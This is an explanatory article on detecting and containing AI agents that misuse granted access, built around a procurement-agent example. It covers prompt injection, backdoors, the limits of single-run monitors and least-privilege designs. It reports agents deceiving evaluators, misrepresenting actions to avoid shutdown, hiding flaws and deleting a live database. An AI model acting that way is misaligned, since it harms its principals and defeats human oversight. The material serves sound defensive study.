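# AI agents that misuse the access they were given: detection and containment

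## What it means for an agent to misuse access it was given

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It misuses its access when it does harm with accounts, tools or data that its owner allowed it to use. For example, it might send a harmful email from its usual mailbox, or approve a payment it was authorised to approve but should have refused. Software that checks permissions allows these actions because the agent has permission to take them. Organisations have long had the same problem with people, which they call insider threat, as when an accountant embezzles using access that came with the job.

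### How an agent works, and what it can touch

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more of it. The model cannot send messages or make payments on its own. The software around it gives it instructions, the task and any material that has come in so far. The model then writes a request to use a tool, which is a program or service such as email, a database, a web browser or a command line. The software runs the request and returns the result to the model, which writes the next request. This repeats until the job ends or something interrupts it. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that carries over from one session to the next. Nearly every tool works through an account with its own login or key. The bank or mail server that receives a request can identify the account, but it cannot tell why the model made the request.

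In May 2026, ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, described much the same parts in guidance written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One scenario from the guidance is a useful running example. A company sets up a procurement agent to read contracts, email suppliers and approve payments. For convenience, the company gives it broad access to the financial systems, the mail and the contract archive, and reviews those permissions once, on the day the agent starts work. Other agents in the company come to rely on its output.

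The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent's granted access is everything its accounts, tools and network connections technically let it do. This agent can approve payment of any invoice to any bank account, rewrite any contract in the archive and send messages to anyone. Its intended task is what the company meant it to do with that access, which is only to pay suppliers what the company owes them for goods it ordered and received.

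Nobody at the company has written down the intended task in full, and probably nobody could. Whether a payment is right depends on whether the goods arrived, whether the price matches the one agreed, and whether the supplier's new bank details came from the supplier. A permission system records simpler facts, such as that an account may approve payments up to a certain sum, but not what the access is for. A careful company can narrow the access to fit the task more closely, but an agent that must be able to approve payments will always be able to approve a wrong one.

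### Three routes to a conflicting aim

A rogue agent, in the broad sense, pursues an aim that conflicts with its principal's. An attack, its training or a badly specified task can cause this.

In the first case, an attacker redirects the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. A supplier's contract might contain a sentence telling any AI that processes it to send the next payment to a different account. This works because the model receives the company's orders and the supplier's contract as one run of text. Developers try to teach the model the difference through training or markers, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, says the underlying technology "inherently does not distinguish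 between the two". An attacker can also come in through a tool. In the agencies' version of the procurement story, someone takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's powers, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

Training can also leave a model with aims that its developers did not want. Developers reward outputs that score well, but those outputs sometimes only imitate what the developers wanted. A procurement agent that was rewarded in training for work that looked finished might approve an invoice without checking the delivery, then report that it had checked. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that agents may behave differently during evaluations, and that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid shutdown or kept quiet about security flaws they had found.

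In the remaining route, the principal asks for the wrong thing, and no attacker or flaw in the model's training is needed. The agencies' example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they force restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming. *OWASP ASI10*, a note on rogue agents from the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes a case closer to purchasing, in which an agent told to minimise costs deletes the company's backups. If the procurement agent is told to bring late payments down to zero, the surest way to obey is to approve every invoice as soon as it arrives.

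The last two routes overlap, because a model can pick up a bad aim from a reward that developers specified badly during training. In practice, they differ in who can fix the fault. The company can rewrite a poor instruction in an afternoon, but a disposition that came from training is present for every customer using the model, and the model developer has to fix it.

Only some misuse involves anything like intent. In a prompt injection, the attacker intends the harm and uses the agent to carry it out. In the late-payments case, the agent follows the wording of its instructions, and no one wishes the company harm. Intent is harder to judge when the misuse comes from training. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate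 access for unauthorised purposes, and argues that the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". It says that AI systems can cause harm unwittingly or intentionally, but its example of intentional harm is a system subverted by a hostile state or a criminal, where the intent is the attacker's.

Scheming, which Martin and Mercer also mention, is better evidence of something like intent in the system itself. Researchers use the term for acting deceptively in pursuit of illegitimate goals while hiding one's real capabilities and objectives. Whether a model that does this intends anything in the human sense is an open philosophical question, but defenders mostly don't need to answer it. If an agent behaves differently when someone is watching, the people responsible for it have to plan as they would for a dishonest employee. The six agencies word the point carefully, referring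 to actions that "humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive".

### The misfeasor and the confused deputy

Two older ideas from computer security cover much of this topic. The first comes from James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultancy's study of how a client could get more security value from its audit trails, the records its computers kept largely for billing. The study sorted threats by whether a person had permission to use the computer and whether they had permission to use the particular data or program. Someone with neither permission is an outsider, and someone with only the first is an insider who gets into data or programs they aren't allowed to use. For someone with both, the study used the word "misfeasance", an old legal term for doing a lawful thing wrongfully. Later security writers called such a person a "misfeasor".

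Anderson's study ranked insiders by how hard they are to find in the records. A masquerader, who uses a colleague's login, is the easiest to find because the intruder's activity is added to the colleague's own. A misfeasor, who misuses their own authorized access, may leave no extra activity, and the hours and files look like those of any other working day. The hardest to find is the clandestine user, who has enough control of the machine to stay out of the records altogether. The study acknowledged that small abuses would escape detection under any circumstances, such as an employee printing Snoopy calendars or retrieving two more records than the job requires. Bulk copying, or reading files outside one's duties, should still show. The study also expected audit records to matter more as access controls improved, because little else would reveal actions that were "authorized but excessive".

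The procurement agent that approves a false invoice fits Anderson's category because it has permission to use the system and to approve the payment. But Anderson's misfeasor is a person who knows what the job is and abuses it. An agent that follows an instruction it found in a contract is more like the compiler Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

A compiler is a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. The compiler in Hardy's story belonged to Tymshare, a firm that sold time on shared computers, and was stored in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write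 because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every check in that sequence worked. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that each fails. The compiler could refuse to write customers' output into SYSX, but some people had every right to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to keep updating the list. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the customer who started it and the licence from Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. A confused deputy is a program in this position, with legitimate powers that someone who lacks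 them can induce it to use.

An agent can easily become a confused deputy. For example, a supplier that cannot approve payments to itself can email a procurement agent that can. The six agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has write access across a company's machines. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no right to delete logs, but the agent does both because its own permissions allow it. NCSC goes further and suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The word "inherently" marks a difference from Hardy's compiler, which mixed up two authorities at one identifiable point, where it opened a file, and could be redesigned to separate them. A language model has no single point to redesign, because any passage of text might work as an instruction.

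Neither idea quite fits the agent with the bad instruction. When it approves every invoice on arrival, it acts for one party, on that party's authority, and does not abuse any trust that it could recognise. This may be part of why current definitions of a rogue agent differ on how to classify it.

### What current definitions take in and leave out

The most widely used list of risks from agents comes from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks. Its top ten for agents, released in December 2025, puts "Rogue Agents" tenth. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), describes the category as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". A month later, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) described rogue agents as compromised or malicious agents that drift from their intended goals and become "autonomous insider threats".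 The standard example is an agent on the coding platform Replit that invented a maintenance task, deleted a live database and then gave misleading answers about it.

OWASP has separate entries for an agent that an attacker steers towards the attacker's goals (Agent Goal Hijack) and for the misuse of inherited authority, where Sotiropoulos places the confused deputy. According to the security company Snyk, the rogue category covers what happens once an agent's behaviour has begun to drift, not the intrusion that may have caused the drift. If a doctored contract causes the procurement agent to misdirect one payment, that is a hijack, but if the agent keeps misdirecting payments after the company has deleted the contract, it has gone rogue. A company looking at the first bad payment cannot tell whether the agent has been hijacked or has gone rogue.

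People who apply the category to real cases find it hard to keep separate from others. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, assigned OWASP's ten codes to 451 records and gave more than one code to 350 of them. Its rule for "Rogue Agents" also covers agents that an adversary operates. This stretches the term considerably, because an agent that a criminal sets up to commit crimes is doing what its principal wants. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes OWASP's lists more generally for giving too little detail on how attacks unfold for a defender to derive controls from them.

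The six-agency guidance uses "rogue agent" more narrowly. Its paragraph on rogue agents describes a single compromised agent in a multi-agent system, which spreads false information to the others and exploits their trust. Nearly all the causes it lists are attacks, such as stolen credentials and tampering with suppliers' components. The guidance covers the uptime agent and the deceptive agent elsewhere, as "behaviour risks". It would therefore treat a procurement agent that worked alone and went wrong because of a poor instruction as a danger, but not as a rogue agent. This difference doesn't matter to someone following the advice, but it could mislead someone comparing different organisations' counts of rogue agents.

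In October 2026 three American agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices, chiefly for organisations that train or test very capable systems, which it calls "super intelligence" or SI. It uses the term "SI control incident", rather than "rogue agent", for a case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether these set the scope of the task or secure human oversight. The policies may be "explicit or implicit", which is useful because an action can then count as an incident even if it passed every permission check. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

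The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. A footnote specifies that prompt injection counts as instruction. So does a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model, even though the fault is then in the model itself. A payment to the wrong account is therefore a control incident if the agent made it unprompted, but not if a line in a contract caused it. The latter can still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which has its own procedures, so the people who discover the payment will often have to investigate before they know which procedure applies. Badly specified tasks are also hard to classify. If a company demanded zero late payments and its agent approved invoices unseen, the definition's reference to implicit policies suggests that the company did not direct this and that the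 case counts, though a lawyer could argue it either way.

Loss of control is a related term for something more extreme than misuse of access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) defines it as a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. A bad payment that the bank can reverse falls far short of that state.

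The broad sense of "rogue agent", which covers misuse caused by an attack, by training or by bad instructions, is the most practical for choosing safeguards. When the agent makes the payment, the company's defences have to handle the same permitted action in all three cases. The cause matters mainly afterwards, when the company repairs the fault.

Proposals for those safeguards take four approaches. The first would restrict what an agent can reach under the rule of least privilege, which gets a program only the access its task requires. The second relies on people or programs that review what the agent does and can raise an alert or block an action. The third is to train and inspect the model until its aims are sound. The fourth treats connected agents as one system, designed so that a fault in one agent does not make the others fail. Most practitioners combine these approaches. ASD's ACSC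 and its partners advise overlapping layers of defence, with no reliance on any single mechanism. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) surveys OWASP controls that range from least privilege and short-lived credentials to behavioural monitoring and circuit breakers between agents.

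## Why permitted actions are hard to flag

A permission check uses very few facts, and supporters of all four approaches start from this difficulty. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a standard model from the 1970s, in which the system keeps a list of entries, each naming a user or program, an object and a right, and allows an operation if it finds a matching entry. An entry for the procurement agent might name the agent's account, the payments system and the right to approve, but it would have no place to record the purpose of an action.

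A designer can add purpose to the list. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) describes rules that let someone perform an action on certain data for a given purpose. The check then depends on whoever states the purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) objected that earlier systems of this kind all assumed actions were already labeled correctly, and offered only intuition for assigning the labels. If the procurement agent labels its own requests, a false invoice will go through as "payment for goods received", just as a true one would.

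### Two payments with the same log

Suppose the procurement agent gets an email from a supplier's usual address, with an invoice for £40,000 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent makes five tool calls:

1. It opens the email and the invoice.
2. It looks up the purchase order, and the price matches.
3. It looks up the delivery record, which shows that the goods arrived.
4. It changes the bank details in the supplier's file.
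5. It approves the payment.

The supplier may have changed banks, or a criminal may have taken over the supplier's mailbox and sent a copy of a genuine invoice with a different account number. If the email has the same wording in both cases, the action logs are identical. A monitor that reads only the log cannot distinguish the two cases, however capable it is.

Similarly, the log may not show the agent's aims. Suppose an agent was rewarded in training for paying quickly and would pay whether or not the goods had arrived. Whenever the delivery record happens to be in order, this agent leaves the same log as a careful one.

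To separate the honest payment from the fraudulent one, the company needs information from elsewhere:

| Outside information | Honest payment | Fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|
| A call to the supplier on a number the company already had | The supplier confirms the change | The supplier knows nothing about it |
| The name on the new bank account | The supplier's | Probably someone else's |
| Sign-in records for the supplier's mailbox | Staff only | A stranger as well |
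| The supplier's accounts a month later | Invoice paid | Invoice still open, and a reminder on its way |

Some of the information needed to judge a payment belongs to other companies, and some doesn't exist until weeks after the payment. To find out whether an agent paid because it had checked the delivery record, the company would have to run the agent again with the record missing and see whether it still paid.

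Some frauds are easier to detect. If the criminal had put an instruction to the agent in the text of a contract, a reviewer could find it in a log that stored everything the agent read, but not in one that stored only the names of the calls.

Tschantz and colleagues made the same argument about people. American medical privacy rules let a physician open a patient's record only for certain purposes, such as treatment or billing. An auditor sees what the physician did, but a physician may do the same things for different purposes, so the auditor can never be sure which purpose it was. The auditor can sometimes rule a purpose out, though. In their example, a physician sends a patient's record to his own private practice, which analyses X-rays. If he sent it before anyone had taken an X-ray, he can't have sent it for treatment, because the practice had nothing to analyse.

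They turned this into a procedure. The auditor models the physician's situation, works out every plan that would best serve the permitted purpose, and checks whether the recorded actions fit any of them. If they fit none, the physician broke the rule. If they fit one, the physician may have complied, but the log doesn't prove it. For the procurement agent, paying the same invoice twice fits no plan for paying what the company owes. But the procedure assumes that the person under audit plans rationally, so an agent that paid twice by mistake would also fail it.

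### Harm spread over several permitted steps

Checking permissions one action at a time can miss harm that results from several actions together. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which every action passes its own check but the combination breaks a policy. In one experiment, a calendar assistant had permission for each disclosure it made, but its user had agreed to only a limited amount of disclosure in total. An agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still went over in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total reduced this to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never went over the limit, even without a guard.

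A monitor with the right memory can therefore catch this kind of harm. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reaches the same conclusion for an assistant that sends email and moves money. Software can exactly enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient, using one counter per recipient per day. It can also exactly enforce a rule that the assistant must send nothing after its user withdraws access. A rule against emailing personal data to strangers is harder to enforce, because something has to judge whether a text contains personal data, and it will make mistakes.

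The running total worked because somebody had decided in advance what to add up. A company can easily cap payments to each supplier, but it is less likely to track how much a supplier could infer about its budget from a dozen individually harmless emails.

The steps can also be far apart in time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a doctored document that an agent retrieves during a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and affects its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session, with no detectable anomaly at either point. A monitor that starts afresh with each session cannot connect the two events. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tested for attacks lasting across sessions.

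### Trusted accounts and unsteady baselines

Misuse is harder to detect when the account is expected to take the action involved, because investigators often begin with an account that has done something unusual. In the procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, the attacker acts through the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". When an employee persuades the patching agent to delete firewall logs, the deletion also appears under the agent's name. Recording who made each request would help in that case, but less so when the prompt came from a document the agent opened on its own.

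Another common method is to learn what an account normally does and flag departures from it. This is difficult with agents because their normal behaviour varies so much. The six agencies note that the same prompt can lead to different actions, because models generate text partly at random and the surrounding material changes between runs. An agent may also start extra tasks or create further agents that its operators don't see. Ag logs are also long, repetitive and loosely structured. A definition of normal behaviour broad enough to avoid constant alarms also leaves room for misuse.

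Even a perfect picture of normal behaviour doesn't help detect a backdoor. A model with a backdoor can act like a sound one until its trigger appears, which might be a phrase, a date or the name of a particular supplier. If the trigger hasn't come up in a year of work, the agent's entire log for that year could have come from either model, just as the log of a single payment could. Tests before deployment will also miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

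### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Schneider's paper gives a precise account of what monitoring can do when a mechanism checks a program's steps as they happen and stops the program if the next step would break a policy. The mechanism has information only about what has happened so far in the current run, not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way.

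Schneider treats a policy as a condition on the whole set of runs that a program can produce. A monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the condition has the form

$$P(\Pi) = \forall \sigma \in \Pi : \hat{P}(\sigma)$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible runs, $\sigma$ is a single run and $\hat{P}$ is the test that the monitor applies to it. In words, the program satisfies the policy if each of its runs passes the test on its own. Two further conditions follow from the monitor's position. It must reject a run as soon as the run has gone wrong, because the program might stop there and never put things right. And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never get to act on it. Policies that meet all these conditions are called safety properties, and they say that some particular bad thing never happens.

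Schneider's example is a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops it at the next attempt to send. Ordinary access control is also a safety property, in which the bad thing is an operation performed without the matching right.

For the procurement agent, "never approve an invoice without a matching delivery record" is a rule of this form. "Every supplier eventually gets paid" is not, because a late payment might still arrive, and a monitor that can only stop the agent cannot make it pay. Schneider's class is also only an upper limit on what such monitors can enforce. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) showed that the class includes some policies that no real monitor can enforce.

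Schneider's result doesn't explain the two identical payment logs. The policy "never pay a criminal who is posing as a supplier" also says that a bad thing never happens, so it has the right form, but the monitor can't observe the bad thing. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons a mechanism may fail to enforce a policy. It may lack the computing power, in which case a better mechanism might succeed, or it may be unable to observe the events that matter, in which case no mechanism with the same view will do better. The payment logs are a failure of observation, and the remedy is to give the monitor more to observe, such as the supplier's answer on the telephone.

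### Rules that no single run can break

Some policies can't be checked from a log of the agent's actions, because whether an action breaks them depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. For example, a company might forbid its procurement agent to let the price in one supplier's sealed bid influence what it tells another supplier. The agent then writes to one bidder, "We would need about five per cent off." Buyers ordinarily write such things, and the message breaks the rule only if the agent would have written something else had a rival's bid been different.

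Schneider had already noted that monitors can't exactly enforce policies on the flow of information. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed this into a general theory. A hyperproperty is a condition on a set of runs taken together, and it need not reduce to a test that each run can pass or fail alone. Their main example is noninterference, the requirement that what users with high clearance do has no effect on what users with low clearance see. Another example, which involves no secrets, is the requirement that a service respond within a second on average across all its runs. Looking at one run can't settle whether the service meets this requirement, because a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. They believe that the flow of information inherently involves "correlations between (not within) executions".

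Pandey and colleagues applied this theory to agents. In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. It can read the whole calendar. In one run the busy period is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant proposes ten o'clock. In the other it is a confidential interview, and the assistant proposes eleven. Both times are free in both runs, so each proposal is fine by itself, but together they show that the choice depended on something the assistant was not supposed to use. The rule that it breaks is

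$$\text{low}(t)=\text{low}(t') \,\wedge\, D(\text{hi}(t))=D(\text{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\text{obs}(t))=\alpha(\text{obs}(t'))$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are two runs, $\text{low}$ is the task and other open inputs, and $\text{hi}$ is the sensitive material. $D$ selects the part of that material the agent may use, $\text{obs}$ is what the agent discloses, and $\alpha$ keeps the features of the disclosure that matter to the policy. If two runs agree on the task and on everything the agent may use, they must agree on what it discloses.

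A monitor that sees one run at a time can't enforce this rule, even if it is built on a very capable model. If $t$ and $t'$ are the same run, the rule holds automatically, because any run agrees with itself. Every run therefore complies when taken alone, so any alarm about a single run is a false alarm, and a monitor that never raises false alarms can't raise any alarms. When nine language models reviewed the scheduling runs one action at a time, eight blocked nothing, but when they saw both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the leak every time.

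The condition about false alarms matters because a monitor could stop every leak by blocking all messages once the assistant has opened the calendar, but that would make the assistant useless. Schneider made the more general point that a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than its owner wanted, but it will then stop harmless runs too.

### What extra knowledge changes

Both impossibility results apply to monitors that see one run and nothing else. Schneider's definition excluded mechanisms with any further information, and he left open how much they could do. Later work has partly answered that question, with more encouraging results than the theorems alone suggest.

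Altering a program before it runs can enforce some policies that a monitor can't. Hamlen and colleagues consider a directory containing a file whose existence should stay secret from untrusted programs. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to decide whether a program behaves exactly as it would if the file weren't there. But the program can be altered to receive a directory listing that omits the file. It then can't react to the file, and nobody has to decide whether it would have. The company could protect its sealed bids in a similar way, by having the agent write to each bidder from a copy of the case that leaves out the rival bids. Pandey and colleagues recommend this for agents, but note that it requires an extra run and loses whatever use the hidden material would have had.

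A monitor can also use knowledge of what else the program might do. In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) studied rules that require every run to have another run that matches it in a certain way. A monitor that sees only the program's runs can never reach a verdict on many of these rules, because a matching run might still turn up later. A monitor that also has a model of the runs the program can produce can sometimes reach a verdict, though its result may still be inconclusive. Their method derives the model from the program's code. Nobody can yet derive a large language model's possible runs from its weights, so designers of agent monitors have to estimate them. The monitor in *ProbGuard* (2025) learns from past runs how an agent tends to move between situations, and raises an alert when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

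Knowledge of the task is usually easier to get. Ray proves that a monitor's information sets a best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions, which no combination of judges using the same information can beat. Better information can improve this trade-off and never worsens it. For the £40,000 invoice, a confirmed telephone call would help more than a second AI reviewer reading the same log.

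Finally, a rule that no single log can prove broken may still leave statistical traces. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the limit for a monitor that reads one log at a time:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that the monitor blocks and the share of clean cases that it lets through. $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probability distributions of logs in clean and violating cases, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the two kinds of log are indistinguishable and the best possible score is 50%. At 0.2 it is 60%, and at 1 a perfect monitor exists. In Xu's example, an assistant might reveal one customer's data to another. If it gives out the wrong street address, the answer looks like any other address, but if it answers "O+"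 when the customer asks for a delivery address, the error is obvious.

The two payment logs in the earlier example were identical because the criminal copied a genuine invoice perfectly. Real fraud is often less careful, and false invoices as a group may differ from true ones in their amounts, timing or wording. The theorems rule out certainty from a single log, but a monitor can still use those differences to flag likely fraud if its owner accepts some false alarms. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare fraud is.

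### The comparison with human insiders

Companies have never been able to observe their employees' intentions either, and their methods for dealing with this are not especially strong. Martin and Mercer write in a RUSI commentary that personnel security practitioners struggle to find valid warning signs even in people, and know even less about what to look for in an AI system. The comparison with employees is useful mainly because investigators lose some of the clues they rely on when the suspect is an agent, but gain others that a person could never provide.

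The most obvious clue that auditors lose with an AI agent is motive. In the example from Tschantz and colleagues, the auditor picks out the physician's referral because the physician owns the practice that will profit from it. An agent has no debts, grievances or side business. Investigators can still look for the person who received the money if a criminal has redirected the agent, but there may be nobody who gained if the fault lies in its training or instructions. An agent told to eliminate late payments may approve false invoices from suppliers it has no connection with.

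Working hours also stop being a useful signal. An accountant who logs in at three in the morning attracts attention, but an agent may work at any hour, and fast enough that many actions in a minute mean little. Past behaviour is also a weaker baseline for an agent than for an employee of ten years whose habits colleagues know. A developer's update can change the model behind the agent overnight, and a new instruction or tool can change the agent's behaviour as much as replacing the employee would. The baseline still has some value, because an agent with one narrow job may be more regular than a person in some respects, such as which tools it calls and in what order.

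In return, the company can record far more. Software can log every document an agent opens and every result a tool returns, whereas nobody logs everything an accountant reads before approving a payment. The six agencies caution that tools may do things outside the system's monitoring boundary, and the agent's own log won't include those actions. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which provides evidence of purpose that the permission check lacked. The agencies advise operators to look for differences between an agent's stated intent and its actions. However, the reasoning is written by the same model, which can leave out what mattered.

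The biggest gain is that the company can repeat a situation with one fact changed, which it can't do with a human accountant. It can run the same agent on the same invoice with the delivery record removed, or on the same negotiation with a different sealed bid. This provides the comparison between runs that the theory of hyperproperties calls for. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way in 80 scheduling episodes, keeping the free times fixed and changing only the hidden reason for the busy ones. They found no leak, which puts the likely rate below about 4% for that task. An early analysis had reported a leak, but the signal came from a difference in phrasing, and the times offered were identical.

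Because agents vary from run to run, a difference between two runs proves little, and the tester has to repeat the comparison. Xu shows that the number of reruns needed grows with the inverse square of the difference the tester wants to detect, so finding an effect one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many. Comparing only one field, such as the proposed time, removes much of the harmless variation but misses anything that leaks through the rest of the message. The tester also has to decide which fact to change, so a backdoor stays hidden unless one of the changes happens to supply its trigger.

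## The case for limiting what an agent can reach

A company can limit what an agent is able to do even if it can't reliably tell why the agent acted. Supporters of access limits assume that any agent may at some point work against its principal, because of an attack, its training or a careless instruction. They therefore arrange its accounts, tools and network connections so that it could do little harm if that happened. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, argues that a prompt injection poses a risk only if the agent has the authority to carry out the injected instructions. For example, an agent that can't send messages outside the company can't leak documents that way, even if it reads instructions to do so.

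Limits of this kind don't depend on the model's judgement. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is not such a limit, because the model can ignore it. Muruaga cites tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which each of 13 leading models complied with attackers' instructions, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker who sent 200 doctored emails would succeed about once on average. If the agent's account has no permission to make payments, the payments system will refuse any payment an attacker tricks the agent into requesting.

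### Least privilege and the confinement problem

Saltzer and Schroeder gave least privilege its classic wording in 1975, writing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so it made sense to limit the damage any one flaw could cause. Limiting privileges would also leave investigators with fewer programs to examine after a misuse. In their airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but can't print the passenger list. A police request for the list has to go to the right level of management.

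Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the customer keeps the program away from all other data, it can still leak the confidential data to the program's owner or do its job badly. Lampson called the prevention of leaks the confinement problem. Complete isolation would solve it, but a program that can't call any other program is rarely useful. His more practical rule was that a confined program may call another only if the customer trusts the second program or confines it too. By this rule, a company that keeps an agent off the internet hasn't confined it if the agent can hand work to another agent that is online.

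Lampson also noticed that a program could leak data through the size of its bill. He proposed that the customer calculate the bill from published prices, while the seller kept the right to refuse the job. He compared this to the purchase orders that industrial buyers use. The procurement agent can use the same arrangement against fraud. If the company always pays the amount on its own purchase order, nothing written on an invoice can raise the payment.

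Lampson saw no general technical way to prevent a program from doing its job badly, other than certifying the program. Limiting what an agent can access still doesn't solve this problem.

### How the limits work on an agent

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend starting with identity, by giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of agents and their roles. When the procurement agent contacts the payments system, it proves that it holds its key, and the system refuses any key that isn't on the register. If several agents share a login, the company can't give one of them less access than the others, or tell afterwards which one acted.

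The agent also needs credentials, the digital passes that let it use a service. Many organisations issue permanent credentials with wide powers. The agencies would replace these with credentials that expire when the job is complete. For example, the company could issue a pass that lets the agent approve one named invoice and expires after ten minutes. Someone who stole the pass the next day could not use it, but an attacker who controlled the agent during those ten minutes could still get that invoice paid.

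The model never needs to see the credential. It can write "approve invoice 4471", and software outside the model can attach the credential and send the request. The model can't reveal the credential because it never enters the text that the model reads and writes. A hijacked agent can still use that software to send a bad request, so the software should also check each request before sending it.

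Delegation can undo all of this. Suppose the procurement agent asks a second agent to summarise a contract. If the second agent inherits the first one's login, it can approve payments, although it only needs to read one file. Muruaga's design calculates a smaller permission at each handover. Two rules set what the receiving agent gets:

$$\text{allowed}_{\text{new}} = \text{allowed}_{\text{giver}} \cap \text{allowed}_{\text{role}}$$

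$$\text{banned}_{\text{new}} = \text{banned}_{\text{giver}} \cup \text{banned}_{\text{role}}$$

The first rule lets the receiving agent use a resource, take a type of action or handle a class of data only if the delegating agent could do so and the receiving agent's own role permits it. The second rule bars the receiving agent from every combination of actions forbidden to either agent. The receiving agent also inherits a running total of the session's risk budget used by earlier agents. Muruaga proves that the set of resources within reach can't grow from one handover to the next. But it can stay the same if the company gives every role the same broad scope.

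Existing standards cover only part of this. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give an app access to, for example, their calendar without giving it their password. An extension called Token Exchange can record that one agent is acting for another, which is acting for a person, and can restrict who may act for whom. According to Muruaga, it doesn't calculate a narrower permission at each handover or take account of what the agent has already done. An OAuth token can permit an agent to read documents and send email, but it can't express a rule against emailing those documents to outsiders. ASD's ACSC and its partners call the relevant standards immature. In the meantime, they advise companies to record every grant of authority and set an expiry time for each.

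Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the system to check every access to every object, and were sceptical of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The agencies describe a customer support agent that relies on permissions it checked at start-up. An attacker takes over its scheduling component and uses those old permissions to reach account functions, then billing and refunds. If the system checks permissions before each action, the company can withdraw one and block the next request that needs it. Speed is a weak reason to skip the check, because 99% of the checks in Muruaga's prototype took less than a quarter of a millisecond, not counting network delays.

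A fresh check can also use the agent's history. Muruaga's software works from a list of forbidden pairs of actions. For example, it blocks an external email if the agent read confidential documents earlier in the session. On InjecAgent, a public set of test attacks, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But the protection depends on the list being complete, and when Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

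A network allowlist names the servers that an agent's machine may contact, and the network blocks all others. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of what is permitted to lists of what is forbidden because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. The procurement agent's allowlist has to include the mail server, so the company must separately limit whom the agent can email.

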